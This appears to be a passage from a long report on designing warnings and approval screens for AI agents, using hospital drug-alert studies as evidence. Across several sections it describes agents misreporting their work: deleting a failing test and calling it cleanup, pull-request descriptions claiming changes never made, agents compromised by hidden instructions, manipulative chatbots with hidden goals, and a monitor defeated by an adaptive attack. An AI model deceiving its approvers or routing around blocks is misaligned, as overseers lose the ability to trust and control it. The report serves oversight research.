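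False warnings also add up across rules. If a screen has 20 independent rules and each wrongly flags 1 percent of good actions, about 18 percent of good actions will get at least one false warning. The team that adds a rule may see only that rule's 1 percent false warning rate.

A warning that is usually false can still be worth reading. At 20 seconds each, the 509 warnings in the first row would take about 2.8 hours to read, or 19 minutes for each bad action. If people recognized every bad action, reading all the warnings would save time whenever a bad action would otherwise waste more than 19 minutes of work. But people stop reading carefully. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and overlook the true ones.

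O'Sullivan and colleagues report that hospitals commonly try to reduce false warnings by filtering them by severity or using the patient's own data. An agent's software can similarly combine several facts before it warns. A rule that flags every deletion of more than 100 files will flag folders that the next build would recreate. If the rule also requires that the files have no backup and that another program has read them recently, it will flag far fewer folders, but it will miss a valuable one that nobody has opened for a year.

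### A hard stop for two drugs

A hard stop is a warning that the user can't dismiss on the screen where it appears. In 2006, a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals tested a nearly hard stop against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic in Septra, the drug in the UCSF overdose. The combination makes serious bleeding much more likely. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes what happened.

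The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new block or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk. The block displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

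The hospital's ethics board was so sure the block would work that it first questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical. The block did change prescribing. After 57 percent of the 194 alerts, clinicians didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5 percent of the 148 cases in the group without the block that would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

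The ethics board then stopped the trial early because the block had interfered with the treatment of four of the 52 patients involved in the alerts. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never got it to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The patients' records showed no specific infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

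The trial doesn't show whether the block did more good than harm, because the researchers didn't count the bleeding it prevented. The ten-minute measure also counts it as a success when a clinician wrongly gives up on a necessary drug. A team that judges a hard stop by how often people comply could make the same mistake.

The wording may have contributed to the delays. The message had instructions for getting the antibiotic in an urgent case, but its only instruction for clinicians who wanted to prescribe warfarin was to stop the antibiotic first. It didn't mention that they could also call the pharmacy.

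The option to enter a reason seems to have caused little trouble. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts, even though it didn't require them to speak to anyone. This is a small sample from one hospital system, but it suggests that a block can still be useful when it includes a quick way past it for a specific, legitimate case.

### When a warning appears and who sees it

*Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* (Kazemi, Fors and colleagues, 2010) tested the timing of warnings in an Iranian newborn ward by comparing two arrangements, each for two months. In the first, resident physicians typed their own orders and saw a warning if a dose or its frequency was wrong. In the second, nurses typed the residents' handwritten orders, and the residents saw any warnings when they countersigned. The nurses never saw the warnings, because the physicians didn't want them to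 know about their errors.

Residents followed 44 percent of the warnings when they entered orders themselves and 68 percent when they countersigned. The share of ordered drugs with an error that reached the patient fell from 12.8 to 7.6 percent. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that typing orders frustrated residents and kept them focused on data entry, whereas at countersignature they could concentrate on the prescription.

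The second period came months after the first, so the residents may have learned to trust the software. They also preferred the new arrangement and knew that the researchers were watching. But the total error rate, including errors that someone caught, was similar in the two periods (17.8 and 16.2 percent), so the improvement seems to have come mostly from how residents responded to the warnings rather than from better initial orders.

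A useful warning can become an annoyance if it appears at the wrong time. Clinicians in the fatigue interviews quickly dismissed warnings that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a warning that appeared when physicians started reviewing a patient's home medications before the pharmacist had finished. Showing a programmer a warning about one agent's plan while they are typing an instruction to another would be a similar mistake. The system could delay the warning until the programmer opens that plan, as long as the agent also waits to carry it out.

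Software can also delay a warning until after the approver has decided. ECRI's *Pharmacotherapy Alerting System Reduces Order-Verification Errors* (2013) describes a 900-bed hospital where software checked orders after pharmacists had verified them and sent an alert if it found signs of a missed error. The alerts, together with feedback to pharmacists soon after each one, made verification more accurate. An agent's software could similarly hold an approved action briefly while it runs a second check. Approvers would judge the plan without relying on a warning and would sometimes learn that they were wrong, which rarely happens when people approve commands.

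But people may resent a mistaken challenge to a decision they have already made. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images. In one condition, they saw the AI's advice before deciding; in another, they saw it only after making a decision the AI disagreed with. When the AI rejected a correct fill, their trust fell by about two points more, on a 100-point scale, if the advice came after their decision. The difference is small, and the results concern trust, not how many errors the pharmacists caught.

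A warning should go to someone who can judge the problem and act on it. The user knows whether the agent should delete the exports folder, but the owner of the reporting program knows whether the program still needs it. Sending the warning to both could help if one of them is clearly responsible for answering. The UCSF warning reached two people, and each had reason to think the other had settled the dose.

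### When people rely on the software to warn them

Automation bias can lead people to follow a false warning, or to assume nothing is wrong because no warning appeared. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both errors in 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study.

Each student prescribed drugs for nine invented patients. One drug on each patient's list was clearly dangerous for that patient, and the others were safe. For some patients, the students knew that the software wasn't checking for errors. For others, it correctly flagged the dangerous drug. For the rest, it flagged a safe drug and missed the dangerous one. The instructions warned that alerts were occasionally wrong and told the students to double-check them in a drug reference built into the software.

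| Software checks | Dangerous drug missed | Safe drug left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the misses, but the students did much worse with wrong alerts than with none. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no clear difference to how much the students relied on the software.

These figures give a rough break-even point. If the software is correct in a share r of the cases with an error, and people respond as the students did, the miss rate will be:

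r × 8.3% + (1 − r) × 77.8%

This is below 49.1 percent when r is more than about 41 percent. Software that was correct 95 percent of the time would reduce misses to about 12 percent, so fairly unreliable warnings could still be better than none. But the calculation leaves out the harm of withholding safe drugs. It also assumes that people would rely no more on good software than on poor software, but Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on software more as it becomes more accurate.

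The experiment can't isolate the effect of a missing alert, because every case with a missing alert also had a false alarm. A student who removed the safe drug may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. An approver could make the same mistake with a long agent plan. After a false warning about step 3, they might think they had found the problem and not check step 9.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, examined how often students opened the reference page for the dangerous drug. They opened it in 47.1 percent of cases when they knew the software wasn't checking, 44.2 percent when it correctly flagged the drug, and only 15.4 percent when it failed to flag the drug.

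When the alert was missing, students overlooked the error in 83 percent of the cases in which they didn't open the page, and in 46 percent even when they did. Some of that gap may reflect more careful students, who both check more and notice more. Pharmacists and experienced doctors might rely less on alerts than students did.

### Showing how sure the software is

Lester and colleagues tested whether pharmacists make better use of AI advice when they can see how uncertain the AI is. One group of 15 pharmacists saw the AI's assessment of whether a pill's imprint, color, shape and score line matched the prescribed drug. Another 15 saw the same assessment plus a chart of the model's confidence, calculated from 50 predictions. The researchers chose images on which the AI was right only 79 percent of the time, instead of its usual 98 percent, so that pharmacists would encounter enough mistakes.

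Combining the reported results for good and bad advice gives these overall rates, with sensitivity calculated as before:

| Advice | Wrong fills rejected | Right fills rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 5.4% | 2.5 |
| Matches only | 90.5% | 4.6% | 3.0 |
| Matches and uncertainty | 95.0% | 7.6% | 3.1 |

Both kinds of advice seem to have helped, although the pharmacists worked on different images when they had no advice. The uncertainty chart mainly made them more likely to reject a fill, even a correct one, and barely improved how well they told right fills from wrong ones. That may be worthwhile when a wrong drug could injure someone. The group with the chart also decided faster on average than the group without it, for every combination of right and wrong advice.

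Lester and colleagues conclude that the chart protected pharmacists from bad advice to accept a wrong fill. Pharmacists rejected 25 of 30 such fills (83.3 percent) with the chart and 23 of 30 (76.7 percent) without it. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, and a difference this small could easily be chance.

The trial also had too few cases to rule out substantial automation bias. But the pharmacists rejected most wrong fills that the AI had approved, whereas the medical students missed most errors without an alert. Experience may explain some of the difference, but the pharmacists could also check more easily. Their screen showed the correct pill beside the filled one, while the students had to open a reference and find the relevant fact. An agent's software can make checking similarly easy by showing the evidence next to the warning.

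### A risk flag for an agent's plan

A label such as "High risk: potentially destructive action" could appear on thousands of harmless deletions. For the exports folder, a more useful flag would be "The nightly report program read this folder at 2 a.m., and it has not been backed up since March", with a link to the log entry for that read. The approver could then keep the folder, back it up first, or ask the program's owner.

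There is modest evidence from drug prescribing that better wording and layout help. HMP Global Learning Network's *Improving Patient Safety* describes a simulation in which 20 prescribers worked with old and redesigned drug alerts. The redesign put the text in a table and moved the relevant patient data closer to the decision. The median number of prescribing errors fell from four to two out of a possible 11, but the redesign changed several features at once, so it isn't clear which ones helped.

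The closest test for agents is the 2026 study of the Consent Ledger by Hossain and colleagues. The ledger's improvement over a plain log could have been due to chance. The ledger appeared on every request, so the study didn't test a warning that appears only when software finds a problem.

A flag should also distinguish a check that found nothing from one that never ran:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
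| Programs on this server that use the folder | **Problem found:** report program, 2 a.m. today |
| Passwords in the files | No match in 214 files, checked at 10:42 |
| Programs on other servers | **Not checked:** no access to their logs |

If the last line were missing, the approver might assume that no other server used the folder. The simulated prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues gives reason to expect this. In the 2019 analysis, students missed 47 percent of the errors when they knew the software wasn't checking, and 77 percent when they thought it was but it gave no alert for the error. The comparison is imperfect because the cases without checking had no false alarms and came with advice to use the reference. Nobody seems to have tested a "not checked" label on an agent's approval screen.

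The second line is deliberately plain because the green check marks in the Magentic-UI study may have added to people's false confidence. "No match in 214 files" describes what the software searched without implying that the plan is safe.

The arithmetic of false warnings applies equally to agents, so interruptions should be rare. It is uncertain how much better people would respond to rare warnings. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but they were answering routine permission prompts, not risk flags. No 2026 experiment seems to vary how often a warning appears on agent requests, when it appears, or how hard it is to dismiss, so for now advice on those choices rests on hospital studies and general reasoning.

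Hard stops may suit agents better than hospitals, because delaying a deletion by a day rarely hurts anyone. But an agent may need to cancel a leaked password or disconnect a server under attack, and blocking it could then do more damage than the action would. The designer should provide a way to lift the block in each such case, and the message should include the name of the person who can lift it and how soon they will answer. The block should also cover every way of causing the same effect, such as the loss of a folder, because an agent that can't use one delete command may find another within seconds.

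## Guarding against a description that misleads

On many approval screens, the agent supplies some of the facts that warnings are based on. If the agent wrongly writes that no program uses a folder, software that relies on the agent's account won't warn the approver.

### Mistaken, redirected and deceptive agents

Suppose the coding agent asks to delete the exports folder and wrongly says that nothing uses it. It may have made an honest mistake, such as searching only the project's code, which doesn't mention the folder, and missing the reporting program that reads it every night. Asking the agent to check again might help, but it could repeat the same search.

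If the agent has read a file containing a prompt injection, the attacker can influence the agent's description of an action as well as the action itself. Asking the agent a follow-up question may then only produce another reassuring answer.

An agent can also misdescribe its plan when no attacker is involved. An agent told to make a project's tests pass could delete a failing test and call the change a cleanup. *DecepEval* (2026) tests for this general kind of deception with 1,532 cases from 28 professional scenarios. Each case has a neutral version and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. The additions increased deception in nine leading models, even those that rarely deceived in the neutral version. Because the cases were designed to bring out deception, they don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

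The approver reads the same false sentence in all three cases and usually can't tell why the agent wrote it. A log entry showing that the reporting program opened the folder at 2 a.m. disproves the sentence whatever the reason. The cause does affect where the log should be kept. An ordinary log is enough to expose an honest mistake, but a redirected or deceptive agent might alter any record it can write to.

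A description can also mislead without saying anything false. This happened in Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts when the agent argued honestly for one of two defensible options. Independent facts help less in such cases because they don't contradict anything the agent has said.

### Wrong descriptions of code changes

A coding agent often finishes a task by submitting a pull request, a set of proposed code changes with a written description for a reviewer. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) used software to score how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests matched the code. For example, a description that mentioned tests lost points if the agent had changed no test files. The software flagged 406 requests, or 1.7 percent, as clear mismatches. That figure is rough because, in a sample of 600 that the researchers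 checked by hand, the software found only about 55 percent of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

The researchers also sorted 432 partly or clearly wrong descriptions by type. In 45.4 percent, the main problem was that the description claimed changes the agent never made. In 22 percent, it left out significant changes. Omissions are probably more dangerous for an approver, because someone will eventually notice that a claimed feature doesn't exist, but an unmentioned change can take effect without anyone reviewing it. The study doesn't establish whether any of the agents meant to deceive.

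Reviewers accepted 28.3 percent of the flagged requests and 80 percent of the others. This gap may not mean that they noticed the mismatches, because 234 of the 406 flagged requests came from one agent, GitHub Copilot, and reviewers accepted only about eight of those. Some of Copilot's requests may have been unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and "work in progress" labels. For the other four agents, the reported figures imply acceptance rates of about 62 percent for flagged requests and 83 percent for the rest. Accepting a flagged request wasn't always a mistake, because the code can be good even when the description is bad.

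*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds, more favorably, that agents' descriptions generally match their changes. Both findings can be true, because the paper measures average similarity in meaning, which can be high even when a description includes one change the agent never made.

### What people notice when an agent is compromised

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice that an agent is working against them. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI daily or frequently. Each person completed three tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or answering email. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task, for instance by hiding instructions in a résumé. Participants didn't know the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether anything in the agent's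 output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | How it appeared | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| Static notice | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | Beside every reply from the agent | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | After suspicious output, until the person acknowledged it | 25.0% |

The overall rate was 14.1 percent. Fewer people could explain what had happened. The figures were apparently 2.7 percent with the static notice and 17.2 percent with the interrupting alert, but the paper is inconsistent about what they measure.

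The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes. The description of the method gives three nearly equal groups of about 100, but the results table gives 183, 60 and 60, and only the table's sizes fit the overall rate of 14.1 percent. If those sizes are right, the gap between the reminder and the alert comes from about three people. Both seem to have worked better than the static notice, but we can't tell from this study which of the two is better.

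Every task contained an attack, so the rate of false alarms could not be measured. A reminder beside every reply might simply make people more likely to answer "unsure", even when the agent is honest.

The interrupting alert helped most when the output was easy to check. It was associated with a rise in noticing from 6.3 to 40 percent for a cover letter and from 9.8 to 50 percent for a web search. For travel booking and email, which were harder to check, the rate rose only to 15 percent. These figures are rough, since each is probably based on about 20 people, but the pattern fits the earlier comparison between Lester's pharmacists and the medical students, who had more trouble checking the software.

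Warnings also reassured some of the people who missed the attack. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety", and many who noticed nothing reported trusting the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts. They seem to have taken the warnings as evidence that the system was protecting them. Technical expertise didn't help. With the static notice, 6.8 percent of technical professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

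These participants were using an agent's work, not approving its plan. People might check more carefully when asked directly for approval, although Anthropic's testers answered such requests and still missed most of the dangerous commands.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

Sometimes the misleading description comes from a web page that both the agent and the person see. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 shopping, social media and video sites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Twenty-two people did half the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, and could either stop the task or let it continue.

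According to the paper's text, people avoided more of the manipulations in 14 of the 16 tasks when they oversaw the agent. But the paper's table shows an improvement in 10 tasks, no change in four and a worse result in two. Each percentage in the table is based on only about 11 people.

The most relevant tasks for an approval screen are those where the agent asked for help. In an earlier test without a person, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. Those five were also the hardest for people:

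| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

On average, people avoided these five manipulations 33 percent of the time when working alone and 54 percent of the time when overseeing the agent. The agent asked at the right moments, but the people overseeing it still let the manipulation through nearly half of the time.

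People avoided more manipulations when overseeing an agent than when working alone, but they noticed fewer of them. They reported no awareness of manipulation in 66 percent of the tasks they oversaw and 59 percent of those they did alone. Many stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided the manipulation without recognizing it. They also tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. One said, "I did not even see other ones."

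Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues suggest that a confirmation should show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which manipulative features it found. But if the agent writes that list, the approver is still relying on the agent's account. Software can record which pages the agent opened and which boxes were ticked, so that part of the list doesn't depend on the agent.

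### When an agent tries to change someone's mind

Two larger studies test whether people can resist an AI system with a hidden aim, though in conversation rather than plan approval. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model or read a set of cards, and gave their opinion again. They could also act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

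The cards and the model both favored one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal without telling it to use those tactics, and told it not to deceive.

On policy and investments, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures. On health, the model with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the model without them strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so one country's results may not apply elsewhere.

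In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies with the instructions and 8.8 percent without them, but the two versions didn't differ significantly in how much they influenced people. An approver who looks for pushy or emotional language could miss much of an agent's influence. Some of the influence measured in the study may have been ordinary persuasion, since it counted any change of opinion or behavior in the intended direction.

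Flagging manipulative tactics seemed to help in a test from October 2026. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal, such as steering them toward risky financial decisions. After the third reply, about half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag they could open to see the phrase, the tactic and the possible hidden motive.

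Participants rated their belief in a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Participants without the flags moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal, while those with the flags moved 3.3 points. The plausible range for the difference was about 8 to 16 points.

But the flags came from the chatbot's own plan, because the researchers made it choose a tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice. A deceptive agent in real use would not supply this information. When the researchers tried a classifier that read only the conversation, its agreement with human readers was barely above chance. Two human readers also agreed only moderately on which tactics a reply contained.

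The chatbot was also manipulative in every conversation, so a notice that merely made people distrust everything they read would have counted as a success. That distrust could also lead them to reject good advice. The test doesn't separate the effect of the opening notice from that of the detailed flags. For an approval screen, checking what an action does looks more reliable than trying to detect manipulation in how the agent describes it.

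### Forged prescriptions

The closest parallel in pharmacy is a forged prescription, written to get approval for a drug that no doctor ordered. The US Drug Enforcement Administration advises pharmacists to look for signs such as unusual quantities, more than one color of ink, and writing that is too neat. These signs can expose a careless forger, but the forger controls all of them. An agent likewise controls the wording of its summary, so clear and confident wording is not evidence that the summary is accurate.

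A better check is to contact the supposed prescriber. *Evaluation of Medicine Abuse Trends in Community Pharmacies* describes pharmacists in southern Europe who checked false prescriptions with the health center named on them. The pharmacist should look up the phone number separately, because a number on a forged prescription may reach an accomplice. An approver who checks an agent's claim by following a link the agent provided has a similar problem, since the attacker may have written the linked page.

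*Are pharmacists on the front lines of the opioid epidemic?* found that pharmacists in Punjab, Pakistan, were reluctant to phone doctors about opioid prescriptions. An approver may be just as reluctant to contact the owner of another program to check a fact, which is a good reason to have software look it up.

US states run databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, so a pharmacist can see that a patient collected the same drug elsewhere last week without relying on the paper prescription or the patient's account. But these records can't prove that a doctor wrote the prescription, and a first forgery in a new name might not raise suspicion. Electronic prescribing offers more protection because the doctor's software sends the order to the pharmacy and the patient never handles it.

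France required doctors to use secured prescription pads for the sleeping pill zolpidem. *Did the New French Regulation of Zolpidem Decrease the Problematic Consumption* reports that zolpidem ranked first in national monitoring of suspicious prescriptions from 2015 to 2017 and fell to fourth in 2018. Prescriptions for the drug also fell, which may explain part of the change. The users in that study got the drug from other people, the black market or several doctors, and forgery wasn't their main fraudulent route.

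None of these figures shows what share of forgeries pharmacists catch, because monitoring counts only the prescriptions that somebody suspected. According to the southern European study, there is no gold standard for finding the rest. The Houston hospital's data had the same limitation, since they covered only reported errors.

### Facts from outside the agent

A separate recorder, like the one behind the Consent Ledger, can expose a false report of an agent's work, as in the case of the shopping cart that held two items instead of three. The agent must not be able to edit the record. A recorder may still miss things. If the agent runs a script, the record may show only that the script ran, not which files it changed.

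A recorder also can't check a plan that the agent hasn't started, because there are no actions to record. Software can instead restrict the agent to what the user approved. If the user approves deleting files from the exports folder, the software allows deletions there and nowhere else. These limits hold even if the agent's description of its plan was false, but they don't protect a file in that folder that the user would have wanted to keep.

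For a single action, the software can store the exact command, build the approval screen from the stored version, and run only that version. If anything in the command changes, it asks for approval again. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested this kind of screen with 15 language models as the approvers. The models refused 30 percent of the bad requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98 percent when they saw a screen built from the action itself. They also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests with the screen and none with the description. Most of those refusals were reactions to placeholder text in the test messages, and without them the rate would have been about 2 percent.

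No people took part, and they would probably do worse, since volunteers in the Consent Ledger study missed many unsafe requests even when they saw the exact tool settings.

Even if a command can't be changed after approval, its effect can change with the state of the system. If a colleague saves new files in the exports folder after the user approves its deletion, the same command will destroy more than the user agreed to. The software can store the list of files with the command, compare it with the folder just before the deletion, and ask again if they differ.

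Linking each claim to its evidence lets an approver check it, but the Microsoft study found that some people won't open the links. It is safer to show the decisive line of evidence on the screen itself, such as "report program, read, 2:00 a.m.", with the name of the system that recorded it. The approver should see the source because a web page or file can contain an attacker's words just as easily as the agent's summary can.

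Approvers may get used to seeing gaps marked "not checked" and stop reading the label, which would help an attacker who can hide an action from the recorder. One remedy is to treat gaps according to what is at stake. An unknown owner might not matter for a temporary file, but an irreversible deletion could wait until someone finds out whether a backup exists.

### When the trusted summary is wrong

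People who know that independent software wrote a summary have good reason to trust it more than the agent's own summary, and may check it less. Hossain and colleagues call such a summary "a new point of trust" and warn that an error stated confidently in it could cause automation bias.

Their own monitor shows how this could happen. It recognized 86 percent of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but 75 percent against a fixed attack strategy adapted to it. With the monitor blocking what it detected, the number of forbidden actions that still went ahead rose from 6 to 12 in 120 runs.

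In the earlier estimate, the monitor's ordinary misses could cancel the ledger's small advantage over the plain log. Under this attack, the same pessimistic calculation gives refusal rates for such violations of about 54 percent with the ledger and 64 percent with the log. Approvers could therefore do worse with a mostly accurate summary than with no summary.

Hossain and colleagues say the next study needs to show people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measure how often they notice. No such test of agent approvals seems to have been published yet. The closest evidence comes from the experiments with wrong automated advice, in which the pharmacists, who could easily check the advice, caught far more errors than the medical students.

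Approvers will therefore probably catch more wrong summaries if the original evidence is beside the summary and quick to compare with it. For the exports folder, the screen could show the sentence "no program has used this folder this week" next to the server's own list of recent reads. The sentence and the list should come from different systems where possible, because if one faulty recorder supplies both, they will agree and both be wrong.

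## Testing the approval step with planted bad plans

A team can learn whether its approvers notice a false summary by showing them one, without waiting for published research. A planted bad plan is a deliberately faulty plan that a tester mixes in with good ones, so the tester knows which plans the approver should refuse.

Such tests can show that a seemingly sensible safeguard doesn't improve protection. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some people approved or refused each action individually. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting things. The people who set rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions.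 They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about.

### Writing the plans

The first step is to write pairs of plans that differ in one fact. For example, both plans might ask to delete the exports folder, but in the good version no program has read the folder for a year, while in the bad version a reporting program read it last night. Each approver sees only one version, chosen at random, so nobody can find the fault by comparing the two. If people refuse both versions equally often, they are reacting to the word "delete" and not to when the folder was last read.

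*SEAM* (2026) used such pairs to test agents, matching each harmful task with a "benign twin". One harmful task involved an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. When asked, models that didn't reason before answering judged that they should stop on 62 to 73 percent of the harmful tasks, but also on 38 to 44 percent of the benign twins. With reasoning, the figures were 90 to 97 percent and 9 to 15 percent.

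Someone other than the author should confirm that each bad plan is bad. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as excessive, including a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 allowed the call, and many of them may have welcomed it. The Dutch pharmacists who write test patients partly avoid this problem by using national guidelines to decide in advance how a pharmacy should handle each error. Even so, Beex-Oosterhuis and de Vogel let pharmacies draw their own conclusions from the feedback, because medication checks are "not always black or white". For agent plans, two or three people could label each plan separately and drop any they disagree about.

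The set should cover several kinds of fault, because people catch some far more often than others. The 34 people who allowed most of the airport calls approved only 21 percent of the public posts about the user's travels and 35 percent of the permanent deletions. For a coding agent, the faults could include:

- the wrong folder or server
- an action that goes beyond the instruction
- a side effect that depends on the current state
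- a violation that builds up over several steps
- a summary that contradicts the evidence beside it

The last would be the test of wrong summaries that Hossain and colleagues call for. The team should report a miss rate for each kind.

### Choosing the share of bad plans

Half the requests in the Consent Ledger study were bad. An even split yields the most information per person, but it probably overstates how well people would do when bad plans are rare. Testing with a realistic share of bad plans takes much longer. If one plan in 100 is bad and each person needs to see six bad ones, they have to read 600 plans, which takes more than three hours at 20 seconds per plan. If one in 1,000 is bad, it takes 33 hours.

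One compromise is to give each person a long run of good plans with a single bad one, as Anthropic did with its testers, and recruit more people. Another is to run the test with two different shares of bad plans, such as one half and one tenth, and measure how much the miss rate rises at the lower share. Hossain and colleagues also recommend varying the share.

Yan's study offers a hint about the effect. Some people reviewed all 18 actions, seven of which were excessive. For another group, software had already approved eight of the required actions, so seven of the ten requests they saw were excessive. This group approved 46 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 40 percent among people who reviewed everything, so a higher share of bad requests didn't visibly help people catch them. But bad requests were far more common in both groups than they are likely to be in real use, and the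 group with software approval may have trusted the software to deal with the worst actions.

### Comparing two screens fairly

Software should assign each approver to a screen at random. If approvers choose for themselves, the careful ones may all pick the same screen. Yan's study began with random assignment, but later recruits all went into the standing-rules group to increase its size. The late recruits may have differed from the rest, so Yan also reports the results for the original random sample. It would have been simpler to keep assigning people at random and accept unequal groups. The order of the plans should also vary, so that the faults don't cluster at the end, when people are tired.

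A team needs to compare a new layout with a screen that shows the same facts, so it can tell whether the arrangement or the extra facts helped. In the Consent Ledger study, a plain log with the same facts as the ledger achieved most of the ledger's improvement over the short description. A team that tested only the short description and the ledger might have built a complicated monitor when a log would have provided most of the benefit.

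For each decision, the team should record whether the person approved the plan, how long they took, how confident they were and why they made that choice. Decision time is hard to interpret without the miss rate and the false rejection rate, because people may decide quickly out of carelessness or because the screen is clear. The team should also compare people's confidence in correct approvals with their confidence in mistaken ones, as in the Magentic-UI study.

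An approver's reason for rejecting a planted bad plan shows whether they found the flaw or were just lucky. They may reject a plan to delete the exports folder because the request looks unfamiliar, without noticing that a program still uses the folder. It is better to ask for the reason after the decision, because having to explain a choice before making it could make people more careful than they would be at work.

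Like Yan, the team should also write down its main measure and its rules for excluding participants before it sees any results.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new screen really lowers the miss rate from 32.5 to 24.2 percent, the rates for the log and the ledger. By convention, it accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of bad-plan decisions needed for each screen is:

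n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. The result is about 460 decisions per screen.

The formula treats every decision as separate evidence, but six decisions by one careless person reveal less than six decisions by different people. To correct for this, the team multiplies n by:

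1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this correction, m is the number of bad plans each person sees, and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With six bad plans each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5. The team then needs about 690 decisions per screen, or 115 people. Showing each person more bad plans reduces the number of people, but with diminishing returns:

| Bad plans per person | Decisions per screen | People per screen |
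|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 460 |
| 3 | 550 | 184 |
| 6 | 690 | 115 |
| 12 | 960 | 81 |
| 24 | 1,510 | 64 |

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a small pilot could give a better estimate. If the correlation were 0.3, the team would need 192 people per screen, each reviewing six bad plans.

Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per screen, which under the assumptions above gave them only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of this size. Their inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence against the ledger. Detecting a difference as large as 55.0 versus 24.2 percent would take only about nine people per screen, though the formula is rough for such small groups.

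A team may need even more people to show that a new screen doesn't increase refusals of good plans. Suppose people refuse 12.5 percent of good plans on both screens, and the team wants to rule out an increase of more than five percentage points. With six good plans per person and the same correlation and power, the team needs about 172 people per screen.

### How hospitals test their software

Hospitals have entered planted unsafe orders into their live systems for years, mostly to test the software. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Results of the PA-PSRS Workgroup on Pharmacy Computer System Safety* (2007) describes a test at 30 volunteer hospitals. It covered the systems pharmacies use to process orders, not the ones prescribers use to enter them (CPOE). Staff invented a patient so that no real patient's record was at risk, then entered 18 unsafe orders and noted which ones the software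 detected.

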